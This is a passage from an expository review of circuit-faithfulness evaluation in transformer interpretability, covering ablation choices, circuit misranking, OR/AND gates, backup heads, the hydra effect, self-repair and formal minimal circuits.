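Research on another kind of network suggests a suitable control. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) studies artificial networks wired according to a connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system. These networks had an advantage over simple random ones, but it disappeared when each node in the random networks also had the same number of incoming and outgoing connections as in the connectome.

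One could generate a random circuit matched for size and position by swapping the destinations of two edges in a transformer circuit. If head A sends to head C, and head B sends to head D, the swap makes A send to D and B send to C. Choosing A and B from one layer, and C and D from a later one, would keep the number of edges between each pair of layers the same. Every component would also keep its number of incoming and outgoing edges. If each component in the original circuit had at least one incoming and one outgoing edge, each would still lie on a complete path after any number of swaps.

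Such a circuit would be connected and have the same size, layers and components as the original. If it were much less faithful, the difference would have to come from the specific pattern of connections. But the experiment could not fully separate the effects of structure and information, because changing where an edge leads also changes which signal arrives there.

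## Replacing parts of a known circuit while keeping its size

Researchers can take a published circuit and swap some of its edges for others, rather than drawing a whole circuit at random. The altered circuit is the same size as the original, so any loss of faithfulness must come from which edges it contains. This reasoning assumes that the faithfulness score is reliable, which Miller and colleagues gave reasons to doubt in 2024 when they retested published circuits without changing any edges.

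### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had tested circuits in the same way. The studies differed in whether they ablated nodes, edges or paths, in what they substituted for the missing signals, and in whether they distinguished between token positions.

The IOI circuit's score of 87 per cent rose to an average of close to 150 per cent when Miller and colleagues tested its edges instead of whole heads. The unlisted connections that a whole-head test leaves in place therefore seem to weaken the model's preference for the right name. Several other choices also affected the score:

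- Resampling gave lower scores than averages did. The difference was clear for whole heads (*p* = 0.00001) but not statistically significant for edges.
- Ignoring token positions lowered the score.
- Taking the average over more prompts raised it.
- Sentences that mention the repeated name first scored higher than sentences that mention it second.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before computing a percentage or average the percentages for each prompt. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.0/2.25, or 89 per cent. Averaging the percentages gives (75 + 200)/2, or 138 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. On single prompts, the IOI circuit's scores varied widely, and a few were in the tens of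 thousands of per cent.

The Docstring circuit was just as sensitive. Its discoverers reported that it predicted the right variable on 58 per cent of prompts, against 56 per cent for the full model. According to *Docstring official*, a documentation page for AutoCircuit, the software that Miller and colleagues released, this result came from a test of whole heads, and the exact list of edges came later. When Miller and colleagues tested the edges, the circuit did far better with averages than with resampling. For this circuit, the score was lower when the test respected token positions than when it ignored them, which suggests that the circuit does important work at positions outside its description. But that description was incomplete, so the positions used in AutoCircuit had to be inferred, and one of the circuit's discoverers endorsed the result as reasonable.

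A third circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Replacing all of the model's activations with averages reduced its accuracy to 33 per cent, which is chance. With resampling, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, which favours a wrong answer.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. Under zero ablation, an IOI circuit is tested on predicting both that a name should come next and which name. When ablated activations are replaced with an average over similar sentences, that average already provides the information that a name should come next, so the circuit is tested only on which name. They also found that three discovery methods perfectly recovered the circuits of two small compiled models once the methods and the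 reference circuits used the same ablation.

The problem persists in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, tests its circuits by resampling. Under mean ablation, a 512-edge Docstring circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92, but Docstring circuits with 512 edges in Llama-3.2-3B and 64 edges in Gemma-3-1B scored 0.

### Exchanging parts at a fixed size

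*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such scores can at least identify the better of two circuits. To create circuits for comparison, the researchers altered 14 reference circuits. Four are published circuits from pretrained language models: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym (in which GPT-2 small completes a three-letter acronym). The other ten come from InterpBench, a set of small transformers built to contain known mechanisms.

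The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a reference circuit of *K* parts. A part is an edge, except in Acronym, where it is an attention head.
2. Remove *k* parts and add *k* parts from outside the circuit.
3. Do this with *k* equal to 1, and then to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 75 per cent of *K*, using 30 random seeds for each.
4. Keep every distinct candidate, however badly it performs.

The procedure fixes only the number of parts. The edits do not have to keep a path from input to output, and new edges do not have to come from the same layers as the old ones. A candidate can therefore fail because its paths are broken, because it has edges in the wrong layers, or because intact paths carry the wrong information.

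InterpBench describes its circuits as sets of nodes, so Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of each node to preserve what the circuit computes. In one task, this turned 30 listed edges into 587. The resulting reference circuits are source-level circuits written out as edges, and many of their edges may do little.

The researchers measured each circuit's behaviour on 100 test prompts under resampling, using three different replacement prompts, or donors, for each test prompt. The score, *Q*, is the percentage of answers that match the intact model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. For Greater-Than, *Q* is the percentage of completions that name a later year.

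| Task (size of reference) | Reference | One part | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (963 edges) | 99.0 | 99.0 | 94.7 | 87.0 | 66.2 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Greater-Than (235 edges) | 99.7 | 99.3 | 95.7 | 93.4 | 78.5 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| Docstring (24 edges) | 34.0 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 27.8 | 23.8 | 13.4 | 10.9 |
| Acronym (8 heads) | 87.7 | 79.3 | – | 79.3 | 69.5 | 48.8 | 27.0 |
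| InterpBench, nine tasks | 98–100 | 91–100 | 69–97 | 54–91 | 29–58 | 3–21 | 3–11 |
| InterpBench, task 111 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 92.5 | 90.3 | 90.2 |

Exchanging one edge in IOI or Greater-Than makes almost no difference on average, but exchanging a fifth of the edges does serious damage. Some columns repeat because 5 per cent of 24 edges rounds to one edge and 10 per cent of 8 heads rounds to one head.

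The lowest scores are probably close to chance. If the IOI answer is a choice between the two names in the sentence, guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. A Greater-Than circuit that output the donor's answer regardless of the prompt would also give a late enough year about half the time. InterpBench task 113 has 30 possible answers, so guessing would score 3.3 per cent, and its candidate circuits scored 3.1 per cent after a 75 per cent exchange.

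Agreement hardly declines on Task 111, perhaps because the same answer is right on most of its prompts. A circuit could then score about 90 per cent without using the prompt, so high agreement on such a task is weak evidence that the circuit works.

### Were the paths broken?

If the edits choose edges uniformly at random, a given four-edge path from the original circuit survives in a candidate with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, after a 20 per cent exchange, and 0.25⁴, or about 0.004, after a 75 per cent exchange. The edits therefore quickly destroy most of the original paths, but they also create new ones, whose number depends on the size of the circuit.

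Replacing 75 per cent of the edges in the IOI circuit adds 722 new ones. These would form about 33 complete paths on average, according to the formula for random circuits in GPT-2 small, without counting the 241 original edges that remain. Most of these candidates are therefore probably connected, yet they do no better than guessing. In Greater-Than, the same exchange adds only 176 edges, which would form an average of 0.05 complete paths on their own. They may still form paths with some of the 59 remaining original edges, but many of these candidates could well be disconnected. The similar final scores on the two tasks may therefore have different causes.

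Two other cases are easier to interpret. The Acronym edits exchange only heads, so paths from the input through the MLPs are always available. Agreement still fell from 87.7 to 27.0 per cent when six of the eight heads changed. The reference circuit for InterpBench task 25 has 72 edges, and too few edges lie outside it to allow a 75 per cent exchange. Every candidate for this task therefore keeps more than half of the model's edges, and a circuit that dense almost certainly has a complete path. Agreement fell from 99.3 to 21.2 per cent after a 50 per cent exchange. In both cases the candidates had paths but lacked the right components or connections.

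### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues then scored every circuit for faithfulness on a separate set of 100 prompts, mainly by KL divergence. They call a pair of equally sized circuits misranked when the circuit with the better faithfulness score has the lower *Q*. In symbols, if *B* is the circuit that behaves better and *W* the one that behaves worse, a misranking is

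*Q*(*B*) > *Q*(*W*) but *F*(*W*) > *F*(*B*)

where *F* is the negative of the KL divergence, so that higher is better. *Q* always uses resampling, while *F* uses resampling, mean or zero ablation.

The table gives the percentage of candidate pairs that each ablation misranked. The numbers in brackets are the average gap in *Q* between the two circuits in those pairs, in percentage points.

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
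|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 (2.8) | 24.7 (6.3) | 19.5 (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 (1.2) | 6.2 (1.1) | 53.4 (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6 (1.5) | 12.7 (3.6) | 18.6 (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8 (4.0) | 20.2 (15.7) | 33.8 (25.5) |
| InterpBench, range over ten tasks | 0.7–16.3 | 1.1–21.6 | 8.4–70.2 |

On Greater-Than, using zero ablation to choose between two candidates is slightly worse than choosing at random. On task 111, all 30 candidates in which 75 per cent of the reference circuit had been replaced ranked above the reference circuit under zero ablation, even though the reference circuit's mechanism is known to be correct.

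Their explanation is what Geng and colleagues call context distortion. Ablating the excluded edges also changes the inputs of the remaining components, so a circuit can score lower because the test removed a signal it needs. Suppose circuit A contains a head that passes on 0.9 of the evidence for the right answer, but only when it receives a constant signal through an edge outside the circuit. Circuit B has the same number of edges but uses a different head, which passes on 0.5 of the evidence and doesn't need the signal. Under resampling, the donor prompt supplies the signal, so A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.5. Zero ablation removes the signal, so A scores 0 and falls below B, which still scores 0.5, even though each circuit has the same paths in both tests.

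Misranking can rise and then fall as more of a circuit is replaced. Under mean ablation, KL divergence wrongly ranked 2 of 30 candidates above the published IOI circuit after a one-edge exchange, 25 of 30 after a 5 per cent exchange, and none after a 50 per cent exchange. This may be because the published circuit makes overconfident predictions. Miller and colleagues found that its logit difference exceeded the model's by about half under mean ablation, so a small exchange could bring its probabilities closer to the model's while adding a few wrong answers. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

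Which metric misranks fewer circuits depends on the task. On IOI under zero ablation, KL divergence misranked 19.5 per cent of candidate pairs and logit difference misranked 79 per cent. On Greater-Than, logit difference misranked 25 per cent and KL divergence 53 per cent. Metrics can also agree and still be wrong. Across the four pretrained-model tasks and three ablations, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit higher in 5,809 of 151,605 comparisons. In 2,378 of these, that circuit was worse by at least 5 points.

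Many of the pairs that resampling misranked differed only slightly in *Q*, so its misranking rates are less alarming than they look. With 100 prompts and three donors, one changed answer on IOI moves *Q* by a third of a point. The median gap among misranked pairs in the four pretrained-model tasks was 1 point, or about three answers in 300, and many such pairs might swap places on a new set of prompts. Resampling misranked only 333 pairs with gaps of 5 points or more, less than 1 per cent of all the pairs tested, and it never ranked a candidate above the reference when the candidate was that much worse. Zero ablation misranked 10,607 pairs with gaps of at least 5 points, about 21 per cent of the total.

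### Misranking among discovered circuits

Random edits might produce circuits that no search would ever return. Geng and colleagues therefore ran four discovery methods, EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask-learning method called Edge-SP, with 30 seeds on each of the 14 tasks. They cut each result to the size of the reference circuit and compared circuits only with others from the same method. These are the percentages of pairs that KL divergence misranked on the four pretrained-model tasks:

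| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

Resampling misranked pairs of discovered circuits two to five times as often as pairs from most of the edited circuits. This is probably due more to the similarity of the discovered circuits than to any special weakness in the methods. The edited pool mixes nearly intact circuits with ruined ones, which almost any score can separate. Among IOI candidates that differ from the reference by a single edge, resampling misranked 26 per cent of pairs, close to the EAP-IG figure. For discovered circuits, the average loss from following the score was small, between 0.9 and 2.0 points under resampling.

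The circuits were often good. On IOI, EAP-IG's circuits matched the model on 98.1 per cent of answers on average, compared with 94.7 for ACDC, 90.5 for EAP and 85.6 for Edge-SP. The published circuit matched on 99.0 per cent, yet 23 of the 30 EAP-IG circuits scored better than it on KL divergence under resampling. A researcher who found one of those 23 could reasonably report it as an improvement.

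On InterpBench, the share of pairs misranked under resampling ranged from 2.5 per cent for EAP-IG to 16.2 per cent for Edge-SP. Many EAP-IG circuits matched the model perfectly, and pairs that tie on *Q* cannot count as misranked.

### Putting some of the signals back

If context distortion causes misranking, undoing part of the distortion should correct the ranking. To test this, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits that KL divergence misranked on both the validation and test prompts. Each pair contained either two discovered circuits or a discovered circuit and a reference. Half the pairs came from the pretrained-model tasks and half from InterpBench. The better circuit in each pair had to lead by at least 0.5 points, and the average lead was 3.36.

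They left both circuits unchanged and restored some of the excluded edges, so that each carried the signal the intact model produces on the same prompt. All other edges behaved as in an ordinary test.

They grouped the excluded edges by the node that receives them. The search restored a random 80 per cent of the groups, then 40, 20, 10 and 5 per cent, with ten attempts at each level. When an attempt succeeded, the next level normally drew its smaller selection from the same groups. A repair counted only if the same restored edges gave the better circuit the lower KL divergence on both sets of prompts.

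| Share of groups restored | Median groups | Median edges | Cases repaired, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 283 | 92 |
| 40% | 5 | 128 | 87 |
| 20% | 2 | 83.5 | 82 |
| 10% | 1 | 31 | 66 |
| 5% | 1 | 17 | 60 |

The search repaired 96 of the 100 cases at some level, including 49 of the 50 that began under resampling. At the 5 per cent level, the typical repair restored 17 edges into a single receiving node. This repair is larger than its label implies, because if ten groups are 80 per cent of the total, a typical case has about 12 groups and one group is closer to 8 per cent. Small repairs were also much rarer on IOI, where the 5 per cent level corrected only 4 of 13 cases.

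These results suggest that a kept path can depend heavily on a few inputs from outside it. Some of these inputs are nearly constant, such as the vector that previous token heads needed in the experiments by Fittschen and colleagues. But a constant input cannot explain the repairs under resampling, because the donor already supplies it. In those 49 cases, the restored edges must have carried something that varied between prompts.

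They may have removed interference from the donor. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) gives direct evidence that such interference happens. It tested published circuits on a million pairs of original and replacement prompts, matched as in the original studies. On the worst inputs, the IOI circuit confidently predicted a name from the replacement prompt, or repeated the subject, although the sentences looked ordinary and the full model completed them correctly. Its worst KL divergence was 15.47 standard deviations above the average, and the Docstring circuit's was 9.97. The Greater-Than circuit gave valid years even on its ten worst inputs.

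The restored edges may also have carried part of the answer. A signal from the intact model reflects everything upstream of it, including components in neither circuit, so restoring an edge gives the receiving node access to complete paths through the rest of the model. If the missing signal is information about the task, the original circuit was incomplete and the ablation correctly exposed the gap. If the signal only keeps a component working normally, the penalty is less justified. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may supply information the circuit would not compute by itself, but their experiment does not separate the two cases.

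The repair rate is also hard to judge without a control. Each case allowed up to 50 attempts. If a restoration had only a 10 per cent chance of reversing the order of two circuits, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would succeed 99.5 per cent of the time. Checking the result on new prompts rules out repairs that fit only the search prompts, but not restorations that happen to favour one circuit on every prompt. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls and did not test whether the location of the restored edges mattered. A useful control would restore signals for correctly ranked pairs and count how often the order became wrong. If that happened nearly as often as the repairs, the 96 repairs would show that rankings are fragile, but not that the intact context makes them more accurate.

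### How good is the yardstick?

*Q* is itself the result of an ablation, since it measures how a circuit behaves when donor signals fill all its excluded edges. This is one of the distorted contexts that the study warns about. When mean or zero ablation misranks a pair of circuits, it disagrees with resampling about which is better, and the study treats resampling as correct. Someone who trusted mean ablation could use it to define *Q* and find that resampling misranks circuits instead. When *F* also uses resampling, the comparison is fairer, but *F* and *Q* can still disagree because they use different prompts or because matching probabilities is different from matching answers.

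Two results still support using *Q* to detect large differences between circuits. The ten InterpBench references, whose mechanisms are known, score between 97.3 and 100 per cent, and *Q* generally falls as an edit destroys more of a reference. Neither result gives much reason to treat a circuit with 98.3 per cent agreement as better than one with 97.7 per cent.

*Q* may also stay high when a circuit loses some paths. The IOI prompts in this study all put the names in the same order, with the repeated name second. If the donor prompts follow that order too, their signals carry the correct position of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads mostly transmit this position, so a circuit could lose the paths that compute it and still receive it from the donor. A high *Q* would then show that the circuit can identify the right name when it is given the position of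 the wrong one.

On Docstring, *Q* has the opposite problem, because the published circuit agrees with the model on only 34 per cent of answers and the best discovery method averages 37. This fits the finding by Miller and colleagues that the circuit's edges do much worse under resampling than under mean ablation, so a measure based on mean ablation would probably have rated the circuit more highly. In most pairs for this task, both circuits fail to reproduce the model's answer on about two thirds of prompts or more. The misranking rate of 5.6 per cent therefore shows how often the score picks the worse of two poor circuits, and gives little evidence of how it would rank a good one.

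*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and using circuits, compares a circuit's faithfulness under patching with how well the model keeps the behaviour when researchers use the circuit to decide which parts to delete. The correlation between the two was significantly negative in one setting, and its sign varied across tasks. Permanently deleting parts is a harsher intervention than replacing their signals, so a circuit that performs well with signals from a similar sentence may fail when those signals are removed entirely.

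## Parallel paths and backup components

An alternative circuit can leave out part of the original and still work if the model has another route to the same answer. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that runs two identical, separate circuits in parallel and answers correctly if either one succeeds. Each circuit alone is faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfect duplicates but expect more redundancy when researchers study a single narrow task.

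How much a circuit can leave out depends on how the model combines its routes.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a component can combine its incoming signals. An AND gate has its effect only if every signal is intact. An OR gate needs at least one intact signal. An ADDER gate loses part of its effect each time a signal is removed.

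They build all three gates in a tiny network where heads A and B each output 1 and a later component receives the sum, *x*. The AND gate computes ReLU(*x* − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The OR gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which equals the smaller of *x* and 1. The ADDER gate passes *x* on unchanged, and in this case B outputs 1.5 instead of 1.

| Path through A | Path through B | AND | OR | ADDER |
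|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| kept | removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| removed | kept | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| removed | removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An alternative circuit must keep both paths into the AND gate but only one path into the OR gate. If it loses one path into the ADDER gate, it keeps 40 or 60 per cent of the effect. The name movers in the IOI circuit behave somewhat like AND gates, because they need one path to supply the name "Mary" and another to direct their attention to that name.

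The path into an OR gate has to be complete. The edge from the input to A cannot be combined with the edge from B to the gate, because the two edges do not connect.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge into the AND and ADDER gates and any one edge into each OR gate. A model with ten two-input OR gates would therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small circuits with the same faithfulness.

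Completeness has the opposite requirement. Chen and colleagues measure it by removing the circuit and checking how badly the rest of the model performs the task. For its removal to disable the task, a circuit must contain every edge into the OR and ADDER gates, but it needs only one edge into each AND gate. Their derivation assumes that each gate feeds the output directly, so it is less reliable for gates deep inside a model.

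### What noising and denoising detect

Noising starts from a clean run and corrupts one signal at a time, while denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores one clean signal at a time. In the truth table, noising begins in the top row and denoising in the bottom row.

| Gate | Output when noising corrupts one path | Output when denoising restores one path |
|---|---|---|
| AND | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 0 |
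| OR | stays at 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| ADDER | falls from 2.5 to 1 or 1.5 | rises from 0 to 1 or 1.5 |

Noising misses the paths into an OR gate because the other path covers for the corrupted one. Denoising misses the paths into an AND gate because restoring one is useless while the other is still corrupted. Most discovery methods use noising, and they treat OR gates differently:

- ACDC corrupts the edge from A, sees no change and cuts it for good. When it then corrupts the edge from B, the output collapses, so it keeps that edge. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead.
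- Edge Pruning also tends to keep one edge, because a second one adds to the circuit's size without improving its faithfulness. Which edge survives depends on the initial values of the masks.
- EAP misses both edges. It takes its gradients in the intact model, where *x* is 2 and the OR gate has already reached its ceiling, so both edges score 0.

Chen and colleagues tested only plain EAP. EAP-IG should do better, because some of its blended inputs fall below the OR gate's ceiling. With five steps, each edge into the OR gate would score 0.4 and each edge into the AND gate would score 0.6.

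### Combining the two on IOI

To find all three kinds of gate, Chen and colleagues search for a circuit that minimises the sum of two distances:

*D*( model on clean prompt ‖ circuit on clean prompt ) + *D*( model on corrupted prompt ‖ circuit on corrupted prompt )

In the first term, the excluded edges carry corrupted signals and the circuit should still give the clean answer. In the second, the excluded edges carry clean signals and the output should still match the corrupted answer. ACDC can use this objective by cutting an edge only if the sum of the two effects is below ACDC's threshold. EAP adds each edge's scores from the two runs, and Edge Pruning learns a set of masks for each term and averages them. The search takes at most about twice as long as before.

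Comparing a noising circuit with a denoising circuit of the same size also gives each edge a label. Edges found only by noising count as AND edges, those found only by denoising count as OR edges, and those found by both count as ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues checked these labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by ablating one or two edges into the same component. The table gives the remaining effect on the output, measured in KL divergence.

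| Edges kept | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| First only | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Second only | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The match with the truth table is very close, but it partly follows from how the edges are labelled. An edge is labelled OR because corrupting it alone made little difference, so ablating it alone would be expected to make little difference too.

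Chen and colleagues next tested completeness by removing circuits of 1,000 edges from GPT-2 small and measuring how accurately the rest of the model did the IOI task. Lower accuracy means a more complete circuit.

| Method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

With all three methods, the combined search found circuits that were more complete, and EAP improved the most. At 5,000 edges, EAP's figure fell from 0.29 under noising to 0.09 under the combined search. Denoising alone achieved most of the improvement. This is expected because the second term of the objective is close to a completeness test. It corrupts the circuit, leaves everything else clean and requires that the model no longer give the right answer.

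On IOI, noising found circuits about as faithful as those from the combined search, except with EAP, where the noising circuits were clearly less faithful. Denoising alone found less faithful circuits. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in an earlier version of the paper that it was hard to show the new circuits were better without a significant gain in faithfulness. The theory predicts little gain, because a second path into an OR gate adds nothing to faithfulness.

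OR gates may also help explain why discovery methods return different circuits on different runs. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that appeared in only one circuit of each pair. For Edge Pruning on IOI with 1,000 edges, noising gave about 90 more such edges than the combined search. If these circuits varied as much as the ones Bhaskar and colleagues found, a pair would differ by roughly 500 edges in total, so the combined search would remove less than a fifth of the variation.

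In the circuits that ACDC found, AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles, while OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. An alternative circuit could probably swap one of those induction heads for another, but it could not replace a head with one of a different kind.

The number of gates of each type depends heavily on the search method. ACDC found AND, OR and ADDER edges in nearly equal numbers, while Edge Pruning found far more ADDER edges, so these proportions are weak evidence about GPT-2 itself. Chen and colleagues also note that the scheme cannot identify other gates, such as XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

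### Backup name movers

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, which surprised them. They repeated their search for heads that directly affect the output and found new heads doing the name movers' job. They called the eight with the largest effect "backup name movers".

Before the removal, only some of these heads were doing a version of the name movers' job. Four closely resembled name movers. Two attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both. One favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the latest clause, which is the second "John".

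A backup can produce the same results as an OR gate when researchers remove components, since the output survives the loss of either route but not both. Before any removal, however, A and B in the truth table's OR gate each send a full signal, so one signal is surplus, whereas a pure backup sends nothing useful until the main component fails.

Denoising cannot find a pure backup because it restores the signal that the component sent in the clean run, which was useless while the main component was working. To distinguish a backup from a parallel path, a researcher has to measure what the component contributes in the intact model and again after removing the main component.

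An alternative circuit built around backup heads could therefore be faithful while following a route that the intact model hardly uses. Whether the backup heads take over may depend on the type of ablation. If they respond to the name movers' output, replacing the activations on the excluded edges with those from another prompt could keep them inactive, while mean or zero ablation could activate them.

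### The hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They tested 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays, and removed one attention layer or MLP at a time by resampling its output from 15 other prompts.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they remove the layer and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also harm the later layers that depend on it.

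In one example, removing the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute substantially more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Removing a layer that directly added 1.0 to the logit would therefore lower it by only about 0.3.

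Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks components and so rewards robustness.

Some of this compensation does not come from a second route. Several late MLPs normally lower the logit of the answer that the model favours. When an attention layer stops supporting that answer, these MLPs lower it less. McGrath and colleagues describe the two mechanisms with a simple model in which the output is *y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*), where *u* is the input and the main component normally sets *x* = *u*:

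- Self-repair: *f* is 0 while *x* = *u*, and becomes *u* if *x* changes. The output is always *u*.
- Erasure: *f* = −*x*. The output is always 0.

Removing *x* leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but only self-repair provides another way to reach the answer. In the study, the direct effect of the missing attention layer at layer 23 of 32 accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how later layers responded. This is weak evidence for backup paths at that depth, because nearly all of the response came from MLPs reducing their erasure.

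The IOI circuit probably includes some of this too, because its negative name movers have less to suppress once the name movers are removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) attributes the backup behaviour partly to such copy suppression.

### Compensation without a second path

Rushing and Nanda extended this work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They resampled each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of the model's training data and defined

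self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

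They attribute a substantial part of self-repair, possibly 30 per cent, to LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. A useful head often writes in the same direction as other components. Removing it shrinks the stream, and LayerNorm compensates by enlarging whatever is left. For a head in the last layer, with nothing else downstream, the change in the logit is

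(*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · change in direct effect

where *S* and *S*′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head adds 0.5 to it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. More than half of the loss has disappeared, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda examined one late head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91 per cent of them under resampling, 99 per cent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

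Later layers also cancel part of what earlier layers write even when no component has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Phi, so it cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit.

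Patrawala and colleagues also found that the correction grows and shrinks with the previous layer's contribution. This could look like self-repair in an ablation experiment. If a layer writes 1.0 in some direction and the next layer removes 0.3 of it, the net contribution is 0.7. Ablating the first layer also removes the correction, so the output in that direction falls by 0.7 instead of 1.0, even though no backup component has taken over.

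A small loss after an ablation is therefore poor evidence that the model has a second path. Edge-level faithfulness tests have less of this problem than removal tests because they fix the signals from outside the circuit, so only the components inside the circuit and LayerNorm can compensate.

### A circuit with no spare parts may not be the smallest

If a model has two routes to an answer, one with three edges and the other with five, and either is enough, then each route is a circuit with no spare parts. Only the first is the smallest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four kinds of minimal circuit that make this distinction exact, whereas Shi and colleagues tested minimality statistically. All four must be faithful:

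- Quasi-minimal: removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit.
- Locally minimal: removing any single part breaks it.
- Subset-minimal: removing any part or group of parts breaks it.
- Cardinally minimal: no faithful circuit has fewer parts.

Their example is a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

*v*₁ = *x*₂, *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁, *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *v*₆ = 0

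The output is the XOR (⊕) of all six components. Any value that appears twice cancels out, so *v*₂ cancels *v*₃, *v*₄ cancels *v*₅, and the network outputs *x*₂. A circuit is faithful if it outputs *x*₂ for every input.

The cardinally minimal circuit is *v*₁ alone. The pair *v*₂ and *v*₄ is subset-minimal, because *x*₁ ⊕ (*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂) = *x*₂ and neither is enough alone. The set *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ is only locally minimal, because removing any one component breaks it but removing *v*₂ and *v*₃ together does not. The full network is only quasi-minimal, because removing *v*₁ breaks it but removing *v*₆ does not. Hadad and colleagues use *v*₁ to *v*₅ as their quasi-minimal example, but that set is also locally minimal.

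This small network has five subset-minimal circuits: *v*₁ alone, and four pairs that combine *v*₂ or *v*₃ with *v*₄ or *v*₅. The pairs (*v*₂, *v*₄) and (*v*₃, *v*₅) share no components, yet both reproduce the network perfectly. Researchers have also reported circuits for a single task in GPT-2 that barely overlap.

Each component reads the input and feeds the output, so all 63 non-empty sets of components have an intact path. Only 16 of them give the right answer, so connectivity does not determine which circuits work here.

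A search that removes one component at a time can miss the small circuits. Starting from the full network, it can remove *v*₆, but removing any other single component then breaks the circuit, so the search stops with five components when one would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can happen in infinitely many networks, including some where one component adds a signal and another subtracts it. ACDC might similarly keep two heads that cancel each other, even though it could safely have removed them together.

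They also show that a one-at-a-time search is certain to reach a subset-minimal circuit when faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. IOI does not always meet this condition. The naive 13-head circuit came closer to the model's logit difference than the 26-head circuit that contains it, so a strict enough threshold would accept the smaller circuit and reject the larger one.

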